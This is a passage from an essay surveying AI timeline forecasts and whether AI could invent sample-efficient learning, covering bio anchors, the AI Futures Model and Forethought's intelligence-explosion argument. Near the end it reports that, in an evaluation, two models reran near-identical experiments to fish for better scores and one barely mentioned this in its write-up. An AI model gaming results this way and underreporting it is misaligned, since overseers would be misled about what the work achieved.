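The other unit is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system, which gave a probability of 15% by 2036. In Davidson's cautious case, the cost of the largest training run would rise to $100 million by 2036 while computation became a hundred times cheaper. Together, these changes would allow a run about 2,200 times the size of GPT-3's, which used 3 × 10^23 operations. In 2025, Greenblatt expected that a run of 10^27 operations would happen soon, which would already exceed that. Computation is a strange thing to count when forecasting progress in learning from little data, because a developer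 can run an existing method at ten times the size without trying a new idea. Counting it makes more sense if researchers can recognise a better method only by testing it at scale.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the method, called the method "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial and that such a trial would reveal little about later ones. Davidson defends the method by arguing that the forecast depends on how the forecaster spreads belief over the total effort required, not on real trials. That belief can be expressed without mentioning trials, for example as "an even chance within 299 years".

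A bigger weakness is that the method excludes all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, trained models learn some new games almost as well as people, so the same omission more likely makes the forecasts too low.

### Counting insights

Another approach is to count insights instead of years. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and built a model that estimates when researchers will have found the rest. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the model fits a straight line to the number of insights since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM, and assumes that the rate will stay the same. The user then estimates what fraction of the necessary insights researchers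 already have.

The default belief is a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail. If researchers have *k* insights and need *K*, it puts the chance that *K* exceeds some larger number *x* at

$$P(K > x) = \left(\frac{k}{x}\right)^{a}.$$

With a steady rate of discovery, *k* is proportional to the *T* years since counting began. The chance of having every insight within another *t* years is therefore

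$$1-\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{a}.$$

When *a* is 1, this becomes *t*/(*T* + *t*), which is almost exactly Laplace's rule. Counting insights adds very little if they arrive steadily, because the count is then roughly proportional to elapsed time.

Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. If the count starts in 1945 and the forecast in 2018, an *a* of about 0.23 reproduces all three figures to within a percentage point. That value implies an 85% chance that AI needs more than twice as many insights as researchers had in 2018, and a 59% chance that it needs more than ten times as many. If *a* were 1, the chance by 2050 would be 30% instead of 8%. The low forecasts therefore come almost entirely from the assumed curve rather than the historical list.

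The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. Epoch AI notes that it could be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% and Davidson's 28%.

### What belongs on the list?

A breakthrough in fast learning should be compared with other inventions that changed how machines learn. Almost anyone's list would include backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error so that training can adjust them all at once. It would also include the Transformer, and probably reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, this last method took off in 2024, just as many people thought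 progress was slowing.

Even these breakthroughs are hard to date. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986, and AlexNet showed its power in 2012. In-context learning, arguably the closest AI has come to fast learning, has no inventor. It became prominent in 2020 because GPT-3, a larger version of an existing design, turned out to be good at it.

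Counting breakthroughs in 1986, 2017 and 2024 gives three in about 40 years, or one every 13 years. At that rate, a 2.5% yearly chance of achieving fast learning means that each new breakthrough has about a one in three chance of delivering it, and a 5.6% yearly chance means about three in four.

Past breakthroughs don't support odds that good. Backpropagation made it practical to train networks with many layers, the Transformer saved computation, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers relies on far more practice than a person would need. None of the three made machines learn from as little experience as people do. Based on those three cases, Laplace's rule gives the next breakthrough a one in five chance of doing so. At the rate such breakthroughs arrive, that is a 1.5% chance per year.

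Using a longer list barely changes the yearly chance. BenchCouncil's *AI100* lists the top 100 AI achievements from 1943 to 2021, about 1.3 a year. If none of those 100 delivered fast learning, the same rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, which makes the yearly chance 1.2%. Combining the long list's rate of arrival with a short list's higher chance per breakthrough would overstate the yearly chance.

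#### How hindsight chooses the examples

BenchCouncil's criteria include wide use or citation by industry or academia, so its list can't contain an idea that people won't recognise as important until 2035. The forum post *More Insight Timelines* describes the Median Group's list as the insights "required for current AI", going back to China's Han dynasty. That excludes ideas that seemed just as promising but led nowhere, as well as ideas required only for future AI.

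The most important cases missing from a count of attempts at data-efficient learning are the failures, which histories of AI rarely include. For example, Vicarious, a company founded in 2010, published a vision program in 2017 that learned to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, from far fewer examples than deep networks needed. Alphabet bought the company in 2022, and deep networks remained the standard.

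Studying only successes can make breakthroughs seem several times more likely than they are. Suppose many fields each pursue a goal that has a one in 300 chance of success every year. After a century, only about 28% of the fields will have succeeded, taking 47 years on average. A historian who studied just those fields would estimate the annual chance of success at about 2%, six times the true figure.

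Davidson's own evidence has this problem. In a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists achievements such as the periodic table, antibiotics and the moon landing, which took 78 years on average. He says he picked them because they succeeded, and he divides his first-trial probability by three to compensate. In the made-up example, the right correction would be to divide by six, and nobody knows what the divisor should be for real research.

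### New laboratories

More researchers are now looking for better learning methods than in most of the years these base rates cover. Some work at Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024. Others work at Flapping Airplanes, which has a narrower aim. Sequoia Capital's *Flapping Airplanes* describes it as a research lab, founded in 2025, "devoted to solving the data efficiency problem". The lab raised $180 million in its first funding round, in January 2026, and Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) puts its valuation at $1.5 billion.

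The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company thinks people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. That estimate is close to the raw ratio of words and has the same faults as a measure of skill. The company may give up gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The second startup in the headline, Core Automation, was founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek and was seeking up to $1 billion for new designs that need far less training data.

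Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab is pursuing continual learning. Their "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarises it, holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. Sutton and Javed consider synthetic training data "a big mistake", and if they are right, practice in simulation will never be enough.

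Other companies are harder to classify. Two Stanford professors founded Noeri (2026), which announced $110 million in November for "self-improving AI" for businesses. An AI could improve itself by working through enormous amounts of company data, so the company's work may have nothing to do with sample efficiency.

Investors' money is weak evidence that any of these efforts will succeed. An investor who expects Flapping Airplanes to be worth $100 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails would break even at a 1.5% chance of success. Investors also sometimes bet on the founders rather than the idea. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn says Sequoia invested partly because some founders are so good that one wants to back them whatever they are working on. He also calls data efficiency the bottleneck for the next stage of AI, but removing a bottleneck can be both valuable and very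 hard.

The money matters more as an input, because it pays for attempts that wouldn't otherwise happen. In a field growing at 4.3% a year, total research doubles in about 16 years. On Davidson's assumptions, suddenly doubling all the research ever done on efficient learning would therefore have the same effect as about 16 years of research at the usual growth rate. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 1956 start, the doubling would raise the chance of success before 2043 from 9% to 16%. The new companies probably add less than that, since they hire many of their researchers from laboratories where some were already working on learning methods. AI systems that do research could add far more.

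The new laboratories could also change how much weight past failures deserve. If developers rarely tried to use less data while text was plentiful, as the LessWrong forecaster argues, the long record of failure is little evidence of how hard the problem is. Counting from 2024 leaves only two failed years. The chance of a breakthrough by 2043 is then 24% with a first-trial probability of 1/50, but only 5% with 1/300.

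## How do models of AI timelines build in learning efficiency?

Many well-known models of AI timelines estimate how much computation an advanced AI would need, or extend a trend in what AI can do, without estimating the chance of a learning breakthrough. One of the inputs contains an implicit assumption about learning efficiency, and changing that input can move the forecast by a decade or more.

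### Biological anchors

In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI). She defined TAI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of transformative AGI is stricter, because it requires the AI to do nearly every job.

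Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020's methods. She then projected how quickly cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would bring that amount within reach. The human brain was her proof that general intelligence is possible, but it isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training, so she used six different answers, or anchors. Four of them use the formula

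$$C = F \times n \times H.$$

*C* is the training computation. *F* is the number of operations the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *n* is the number of data points needed to train the model, which grows with its number of parameters. *H* is the horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *H* may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for running a company.

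The weights and central estimates in the table below come from Epoch AI's summary of the report. The last two columns show a simplified calculation of how many years after 2020 developers would reach each estimate. The calculation starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations and assumes that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows at a constant rate.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
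|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain does from birth to 32 | 5% | 10^28 | 8 | 4 |
| Short horizon: up to 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 | 15 | 8 |
| Genome: a long horizon, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | 17 | 9 |
| Medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon: 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 | 24 | 13 |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 31 | 17 |

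The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra also expected growth to eventually slow, so her own dates were later than the 3.6 column suggests. She gave transformative AI about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

Only the lifetime anchor assumes that machines learn about as efficiently as people. Cotra gave it a weight of just 5%, partly because human-designed machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The anchor also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would already have produced transformative AI.

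A long-horizon example shows how different the assumptions are. Suppose a model does 10^16 operations per subjective second and needs 3 × 10^14 data points, each of which takes five weeks (3 × 10^6 seconds) of experience. Then

$$C = 10^{16} \times 3\times10^{14} \times 3\times10^{6} \approx 10^{37}.$$

This model needs nearly 30 trillion years of experience and the person in the lifetime anchor needs 32 years, so the person is almost a trillion times as sample-efficient. The gap in computation is smaller, a billionfold, because the lifetime anchor's 10^28 operations over 32 years average a thousand times as many per second as in this example. At the far end of the long-horizon range, a single data point lasts 32 years, as long as all of the person's learning.

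A billionfold difference sounds decisive, but at 3.6 times a year it delays the forecast by 16 years, and at 10.7 times by nine.

The weight on the lifetime anchor mostly affects near-term probabilities. Suppose a forecaster raises it from 5% to 25%, cuts the other weights in proportion, and assumes that the AI being forecast is certain to arrive by 2050 if the lifetime anchor is right. The chance of arrival before 2050 then rises from 47% to about 58%. The chance before 2030 could more than triple, to as much as 27%.

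#### What went wrong with the forecast

Learning efficiency also enters through the rate of algorithmic progress, and Cotra's largest error was underestimating this rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. Together with smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would move the medium-horizon date in the table from 2040 to 2032.

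Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She based her estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed somewhat slower progress than they found, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Astral Codex Ten finds that the choice of anchors mattered much less. Using only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

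Cotra distinguished steady progress from "breakthrough" progress that makes an impossible training run feasible. A single growth rate can't represent a breakthrough well. She also capped algorithmic improvement under each anchor. Under the lifetime anchor, the computation needed could fall at most about a hundredfold by 2100, from 10^28 operations to 10^26, presumably because a machine that already learns about as efficiently as a person has less room to improve.

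At the faster growth rate, developers would have passed the lifetime anchor's central estimate around the end of 2024. AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is some evidence against that anchor, though not strong evidence, because Cotra's range for each anchor covered many powers of ten.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate to about 2040 and gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One of her reasons was that short-horizon training might be enough. This is a change of mind about learning efficiency, because a model that can learn to manage long projects from feedback on short tasks needs far less experience than the long-horizon anchor assumes.

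A reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what AI needs. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution had to build brains that learn from little data. Developers can collect more data, so a model much smaller than a brain might reach human level by training on far more than any person could take in.

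### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, bases its estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. It starts from a task that would probably be transformative if AI mastered it, such as writing scientific papers that an expert can't distinguish from real ones. It then calculates how much training a model would need for its writing to be that hard to tell apart from a person's.

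The calculation uses the Chinchilla formula, in which *L* is a model's error and *E* is the error of a perfect predictor. Each token of the model's writing gives an ideal judge *L* − *E* units of evidence on average. If the judge wants odds of *R* to one, and a human judge needs *s* times as many tokens as an ideal one, the number of tokens the human needs is roughly

$$k = \frac{s \ln R}{L - E}.$$

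Epoch AI's staff polled themselves for *k* and *s*. Their 80% range for *k* was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a typical scientific paper is about 5,600). Their middle estimate for *s* was 53, and they call *s* perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

If *k* is 21,000 tokens, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and the odds are ten to one, the model's avoidable error has to fall to about 0.006 per token. With the best split between model size and data, that takes about 10^34 operations and 2 × 10^18 tokens, nine billion times as many as an adult has heard and read. Nobody has that much text, and the formula was fitted to vastly smaller models.

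Epoch AI regards such a result as a "soft-upper bound" because somebody may find a more efficient way to automate good reasoning than training huge models to imitate people. The Direct Approach therefore includes a learning breakthrough only as a reason its result might be too high.

The model corrects for this by shrinking the distance between each estimate and 10^25 operations by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. In the example above, the requirement falls about 350-fold, to 2 × 10^31. That brings the date forward by two and a half years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or by four and a half years if it grows 3.6-fold. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few powers of ten too high if today's kind of model remained dominant. The correction wasn't designed for a human-like learner, which would probably be a different kind of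 model.

With its default settings, Epoch AI's model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050, with a median date of 2029. The defaults also limit total algorithmic progress after 2023. The central estimate of that limit is about 160,000-fold, compared with a hundredfold in Cotra's lifetime anchor. Epoch AI says the output shows what would follow if current trends continued, and doesn't represent its authors' overall view.

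Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's model in much the same way. Cotra thought the model gave too little probability to transformative AI at later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up 2020's methods. A forecaster who uses either model should therefore add the chance that a learning breakthrough arrives before the required computation is available, which can only make the forecast date earlier. Treating the breakthrough as a required step can only make the date later.

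### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), from the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted when AI would automate programming at the companies that develop AI. It defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company does, much faster and more cheaply.

One of their methods extended a trend measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the figure was 15 minutes in early 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to double every four and a half months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the task length AI had to reach was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years.

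Their other method started from the date when AI would master a set of short research tasks, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, about seven for cost and speed, six for working without outside feedback, and about six in total for large codebases, parallel projects and specialised skills. Another five and a half months covered everything else.

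The forecast has no separate gap for continual learning or sample efficiency. They could count as specialised skills, for which Lifland allowed 1.7 months because fine-tuning a model for a new use is usually quick. Otherwise they belong with the unknowns, for which his 80% range ended at 30 months. If the unknowns included a learning method that took ten years to invent, the total for all the gaps would rise from about 42 months to 157. Lifland's overall median date for the superhuman coder was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028.

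The scenario does describe some progress. In October 2027, many thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-3 do research and narrow the gap with people in learning, but the resulting system is still around 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain. Greenblatt estimated that a lifetime of human thought takes 3 × 10^23 operations, so the system would need about 10^27 to learn as much as a person does. He expected training runs of that size soon, so even a very inefficient learner could be feasible.

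The scenario gives no figure for data efficiency because its writers, who had wanted to include one, couldn't settle on a good definition. They explained in an online discussion that AI starts 2027 about as data-efficient as it was in 2025 and surpasses people by the end of the year. In the scenario, automated research therefore produces fast learning, and AI can begin that research before it learns fast.

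#### The model since December 2025

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier forecasts. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for code. The model then simulates how computation, researchers and AI's own work increase effective compute.

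The model would count a better learning method as a gain in software efficiency, like any other improvement. It also implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thought data might hold AI back more than the model assumes. Mainly for that reason and to allow for unknown errors, he moved his middle date from late 2030 to mid-2032, so doubts about learning added at most about a year and a half to his forecast.

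Kokotajlo wrote that continual learning and data efficiency seemed to him especially plausible limitations of current AI. He wasn't sure whether AI had covered more than a small fraction of the distance to human level, but he doubted that automating AI research required either. Developers could pool experience from every copy in use, give models huge collections of notes, and update the weights regularly. He wondered whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope, which would have made breakthroughs a separate part of the model.

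His date for the Automated Coder depended strongly on the shape of METR's trend. In his preferred version each doubling gets easier. Switching to a constant doubling time delayed the date by five years, to 2034, while using the faster doubling time of recent models gave 2030. If poor learning kept AI from longer projects, each doubling would presumably get harder instead, and the delay would be larger than in either of these cases.

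The dates have since moved closer. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August, on the assumption that nobody slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
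|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. The model doesn't separately account for a missing invention, so the latest dates have to reflect any doubt about whether AI needs one.

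By August the team preferred to extend a different trend, the speedup that AI gives programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21\ \text{months},$$

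so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. This calculation contains no assumption about how AI learns, except that its limitations won't stop the trend first.

The team shortened its forecasts again in November, after METR reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

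Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had earlier given a 50% chance that AI would learn office work like a person by 2032.

### Why an explicit requirement lowers the forecast so much

In the computation-based models, developers can make up for poor learning by using more computation. A learner that needs a thousand times as much computation arrives about three years later if effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, or about five years later if it grows 3.6 times a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead list the invention of fast learning as a requirement. They give it a 40% chance, which removes 60% of the remaining probability however much computation developers have.

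The right treatment depends on whether more computation can make up for missing experience, as it often can in programming but not in teaching. Cotra's horizon length converts slow feedback into a need for more computation, but training would also require a source of thirty trillion years of experience. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's step directly addresses the calendar time needed to gather experience.

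The milestones differ too. An Automated Coder only has to write code, so someone could expect it in 2028 and, without contradiction, still think AI is unlikely to do nearly every job by 2043. The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work is harder to reconcile with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, because feedback in office work is often slow. The Project's forecast relies on automated research producing, within months, whatever learning methods those jobs need.

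Trend-based models also depend on unspecified future inventions. METR's trend and the estimates of algorithmic progress already include the benefits of past ideas, so extending them assumes that researchers will keep finding ideas about as good. Extending these trends has worked well so far. Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model partly because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no shift of that size had happened by 2026, and when John Crox put updated growth rates into a later model by Davidson that builds on Cotra's, it predicted AGI in 2030. But this record comes mostly from skills that developers can measure and train for, so it is much weaker evidence about skills that an AI has to learn from a few months with one employer.

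A forecaster can combine the two approaches by estimating the chance *w* that existing kinds of training are enough. Suppose AI that can do nearly all office work has a 90% chance of arriving by 2043 if they are enough. If they aren't, suppose that it needs a breakthrough with a 2.5% yearly chance, which comes to 34% by then. The overall chance is

$$0.9\,w + 0.34\,(1-w).$$

Someone who is 90% sure that existing training is enough gets 84%, and someone who is 10% sure gets 40%. They agree on every trend and on how often breakthroughs arrive, so the whole difference comes from *w*, which is not listed as an input in any of these models.

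## Could AI systems invent the method themselves?

A forecaster who gives a breakthrough the same chance every year assumes the search will continue at roughly its present pace. That assumption could be badly wrong if AI takes over AI research, which Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both expect to happen before AI learns as efficiently as people do. A model needs enormous amounts of text and practice to become good at machine-learning research, but the text already exists, much of the practice runs on a computer, and the developer has to train the model only once. Thousands of copies could then look for a method that needs far less text and practice.

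According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the laboratories plan to handle jobs that are too varied to train for in advance by having AI systems invent the method themselves. If the plan works, the pace of human research is a poor guide to when the method will arrive.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered this possibility in September 2026. It expects progress in three overlapping phases. First, companies scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research, that is, until a company would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The second phase is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI does better research, while the number of chips stays roughly constant. Third, AI learns the jobs in the rest of the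 economy.

When AI first matches human researchers, people and AI together could do perhaps ten times as much research as people alone, because people could leave the execution to AI and concentrate on planning. Forethought attributes about half of software progress to research labour and the rest to computation. Ten times the labour would therefore make software progress about three times as fast (10^0.5), and overall AI progress about twice as fast. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

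These AI researchers would still be poor at learning from little data, but they would match people because they are fast, numerous and extremely well read. Forethought expects them to find a sample-efficient learning method during the second phase, before AI has learned most jobs.

Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do, so a method developed on code and mathematics need not fail on jobs outside the data centre. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero procedure produced strong players of both. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn while living as hunters, and they now use it to study string theory.

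Developers can also test whether a method transfers to new domains, which evolution couldn't do. They could develop a method on programming problems, try it on *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and government IT systems, and keep only what works in all of these domains.

The examples are weaker evidence for efficiency than for transfer, because a method can work in many fields and be sample-efficient in only a few of them. AlphaZero's procedure doesn't help much with driving, and robots that use the Transformer still need far more demonstrations than a person would.

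#### How efficient could it become?

Forethought thinks that by the end of the intelligence explosion, AI's sample efficiency on real work will probably be "as good as or better than humans", though surpassing humans is more speculative than matching them. It is unsure whether training from random weights will reach that level. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does, but expects this approach to require models that store wordless "thoughts" instead of written notes. AI could also generate practice material from a small amount of real experience, or search for entirely new designs.

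AI might not need to match people's sample efficiency to do their jobs as well as they do. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This would produce over 300 years of experience, more than ten times what a person gets in a 30-year career. An AI with a tenth of a person's sample efficiency might therefore reach the same standard if recordings were as useful as doing the work, though they probably aren't.

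Skills specific to one job would take longer, because the AI would have only one person to learn from. Companies might also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks developers could offer a high price for the data or agree to use it only in that company's own AI. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would automate most work within a year of the explosion.

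#### The paradigm tax and the human ceiling

Forethought identifies two ways a shortage of data would slow down AI systems that do research, and calls the first a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, there would be only a few AI-written papers about it, too few for an inefficient learner to master it. AI might then match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on the ones it invented.

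A company could have AI write the large and varied collection of examples that the current learning method needs. It could also look for a better method, which would reduce the number of examples it has to produce.

The second problem is that the quality of human examples has a limit, and developers are already close to it in some fields. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. To pass that limit, AI has to either think for a long time to produce an example better than any it has seen, or set itself problems whose answers it can check but can't yet produce. Forethought expects both to work, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one.

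Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. If an explosion would otherwise take four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence, the delays might stretch those periods to 6 and 1.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the explosion's length. This assumes that later inventions are about as hard for AI to absorb as earlier ones. If each new design resembled human writing less than the last, the proportional delay would grow.

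#### Could automation need fast learning first?

In June, Patel asked whether AI without human-level sample efficiency could solve the problems that remain in reaching it, and left his answer for a later essay. He thinks many people either dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research or assume that it would produce something godlike, and that hardly anyone works out what very rapid progress starting from language models would look like.

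A reader of Forethought's article argued that an intelligence explosion might be difficult before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency, because good researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running and, when the field changes quickly, have to update that sense from very few results.

Forethought's article partly anticipates this by predicting that people will keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. It argues that if those people left, AI would have to compensate with constant checking and very long deliberation, but would still keep up because of its advantages elsewhere. This is plausible for most research tasks but less convincing for choosing a new direction, where a wrong choice can waste a year of experiments.

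### Computation for experiments

Forethought considers computation a more serious obstacle than data. Suppose that each doubling of all the research ever done makes AI software 2^*r* times as efficient. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed, so AI does research at a speed proportional to the software's efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.75, each takes about 26% more time, and progress slows. Forethought's estimate that algorithmic progress might be half as fast without growth in training computation would halve *r*, which could be enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown.

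Limited computing power may slow research on sample efficiency less than other AI research. The Slowrun contest trains on only 100 million tokens, so a lab can try many ideas with far less computing power than a frontier training run needs. But some benefits disappear when models train on more text, as the benefit from cellular automata did. AI researchers would therefore have to repeat their best results at larger scale, and the supply of chips would limit how often they could do that.

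### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, predicts that the test scores of AI researchers in an isolated data centre would rise while their ability to do anything outside it barely changed. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed observes that AI systems become good at what they practise. Programming is unusual because the internet holds the work itself, as code. For most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, there is no public archive of start-ups negotiating with investors. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some.

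Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Customers and voters reveal what they want by reacting to a real offer, so nobody can put those reactions into a simulator beforehand. Automated grading is unreliable too. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on a well-known programming benchmark.

This is a strong argument against AI being able to run a large company as soon as it is deployed, but a weaker one against AI being deployed with the ability to learn how. New graduates also have no data about their future employer, and they get it by working there.

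Reed anticipates that reply, and asks how AI researchers could tell which of two continual-learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Researchers do have some problems to test on. ARC-AGI-3 and *Earthborne Rangers* measure learning in unfamiliar games. *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks, requires an AI to improve one part of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at larger scale. Companies are also in contact with their users, as Cursor's regular updates show.

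Slow jobs remain a problem, though. A method that does well over ten playthroughs of a board game might do badly over six months as a video editor, and adding more AI researchers wouldn't shorten a six-month trial. They could try hundreds of methods at once, but if each round had to wait for the last, only 20 rounds would fit into ten years. Reed's objection therefore seems a better reason to expect delay than failure.

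### Can AI do this kind of research yet?

The most direct evidence comes from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether AI can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent research paper. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to teach itself from its own mistakes. Forethought lists self-distillation among the promising ways to learn more from less real data, so the discovery being tested is unusually close to a method that would let AI learn faster than humans.

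Two models that hadn't seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. They had to develop a training technique that beat a strong existing method. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

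Both models also repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final write-up barely mentioned them. A laboratory that relied on thousands of such AI researchers would have to check all their results.

Owen and Bye then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it only partly reconstructed SDPO and fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Implementing the idea was therefore difficult even for models that probably didn't have to invent it. The test covers only one discovery, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. It is good evidence that AI couldn't reliably do this work in mid-2026, but weak evidence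 about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

#### METR's findings

In METR's results, models seem to do much better on tasks with a clear score. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task public models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation.

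Models did less well on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Work on sample efficiency depends on this skill because AI researchers would need good tests to tell a better learner from one that had merely adapted to the old tests.

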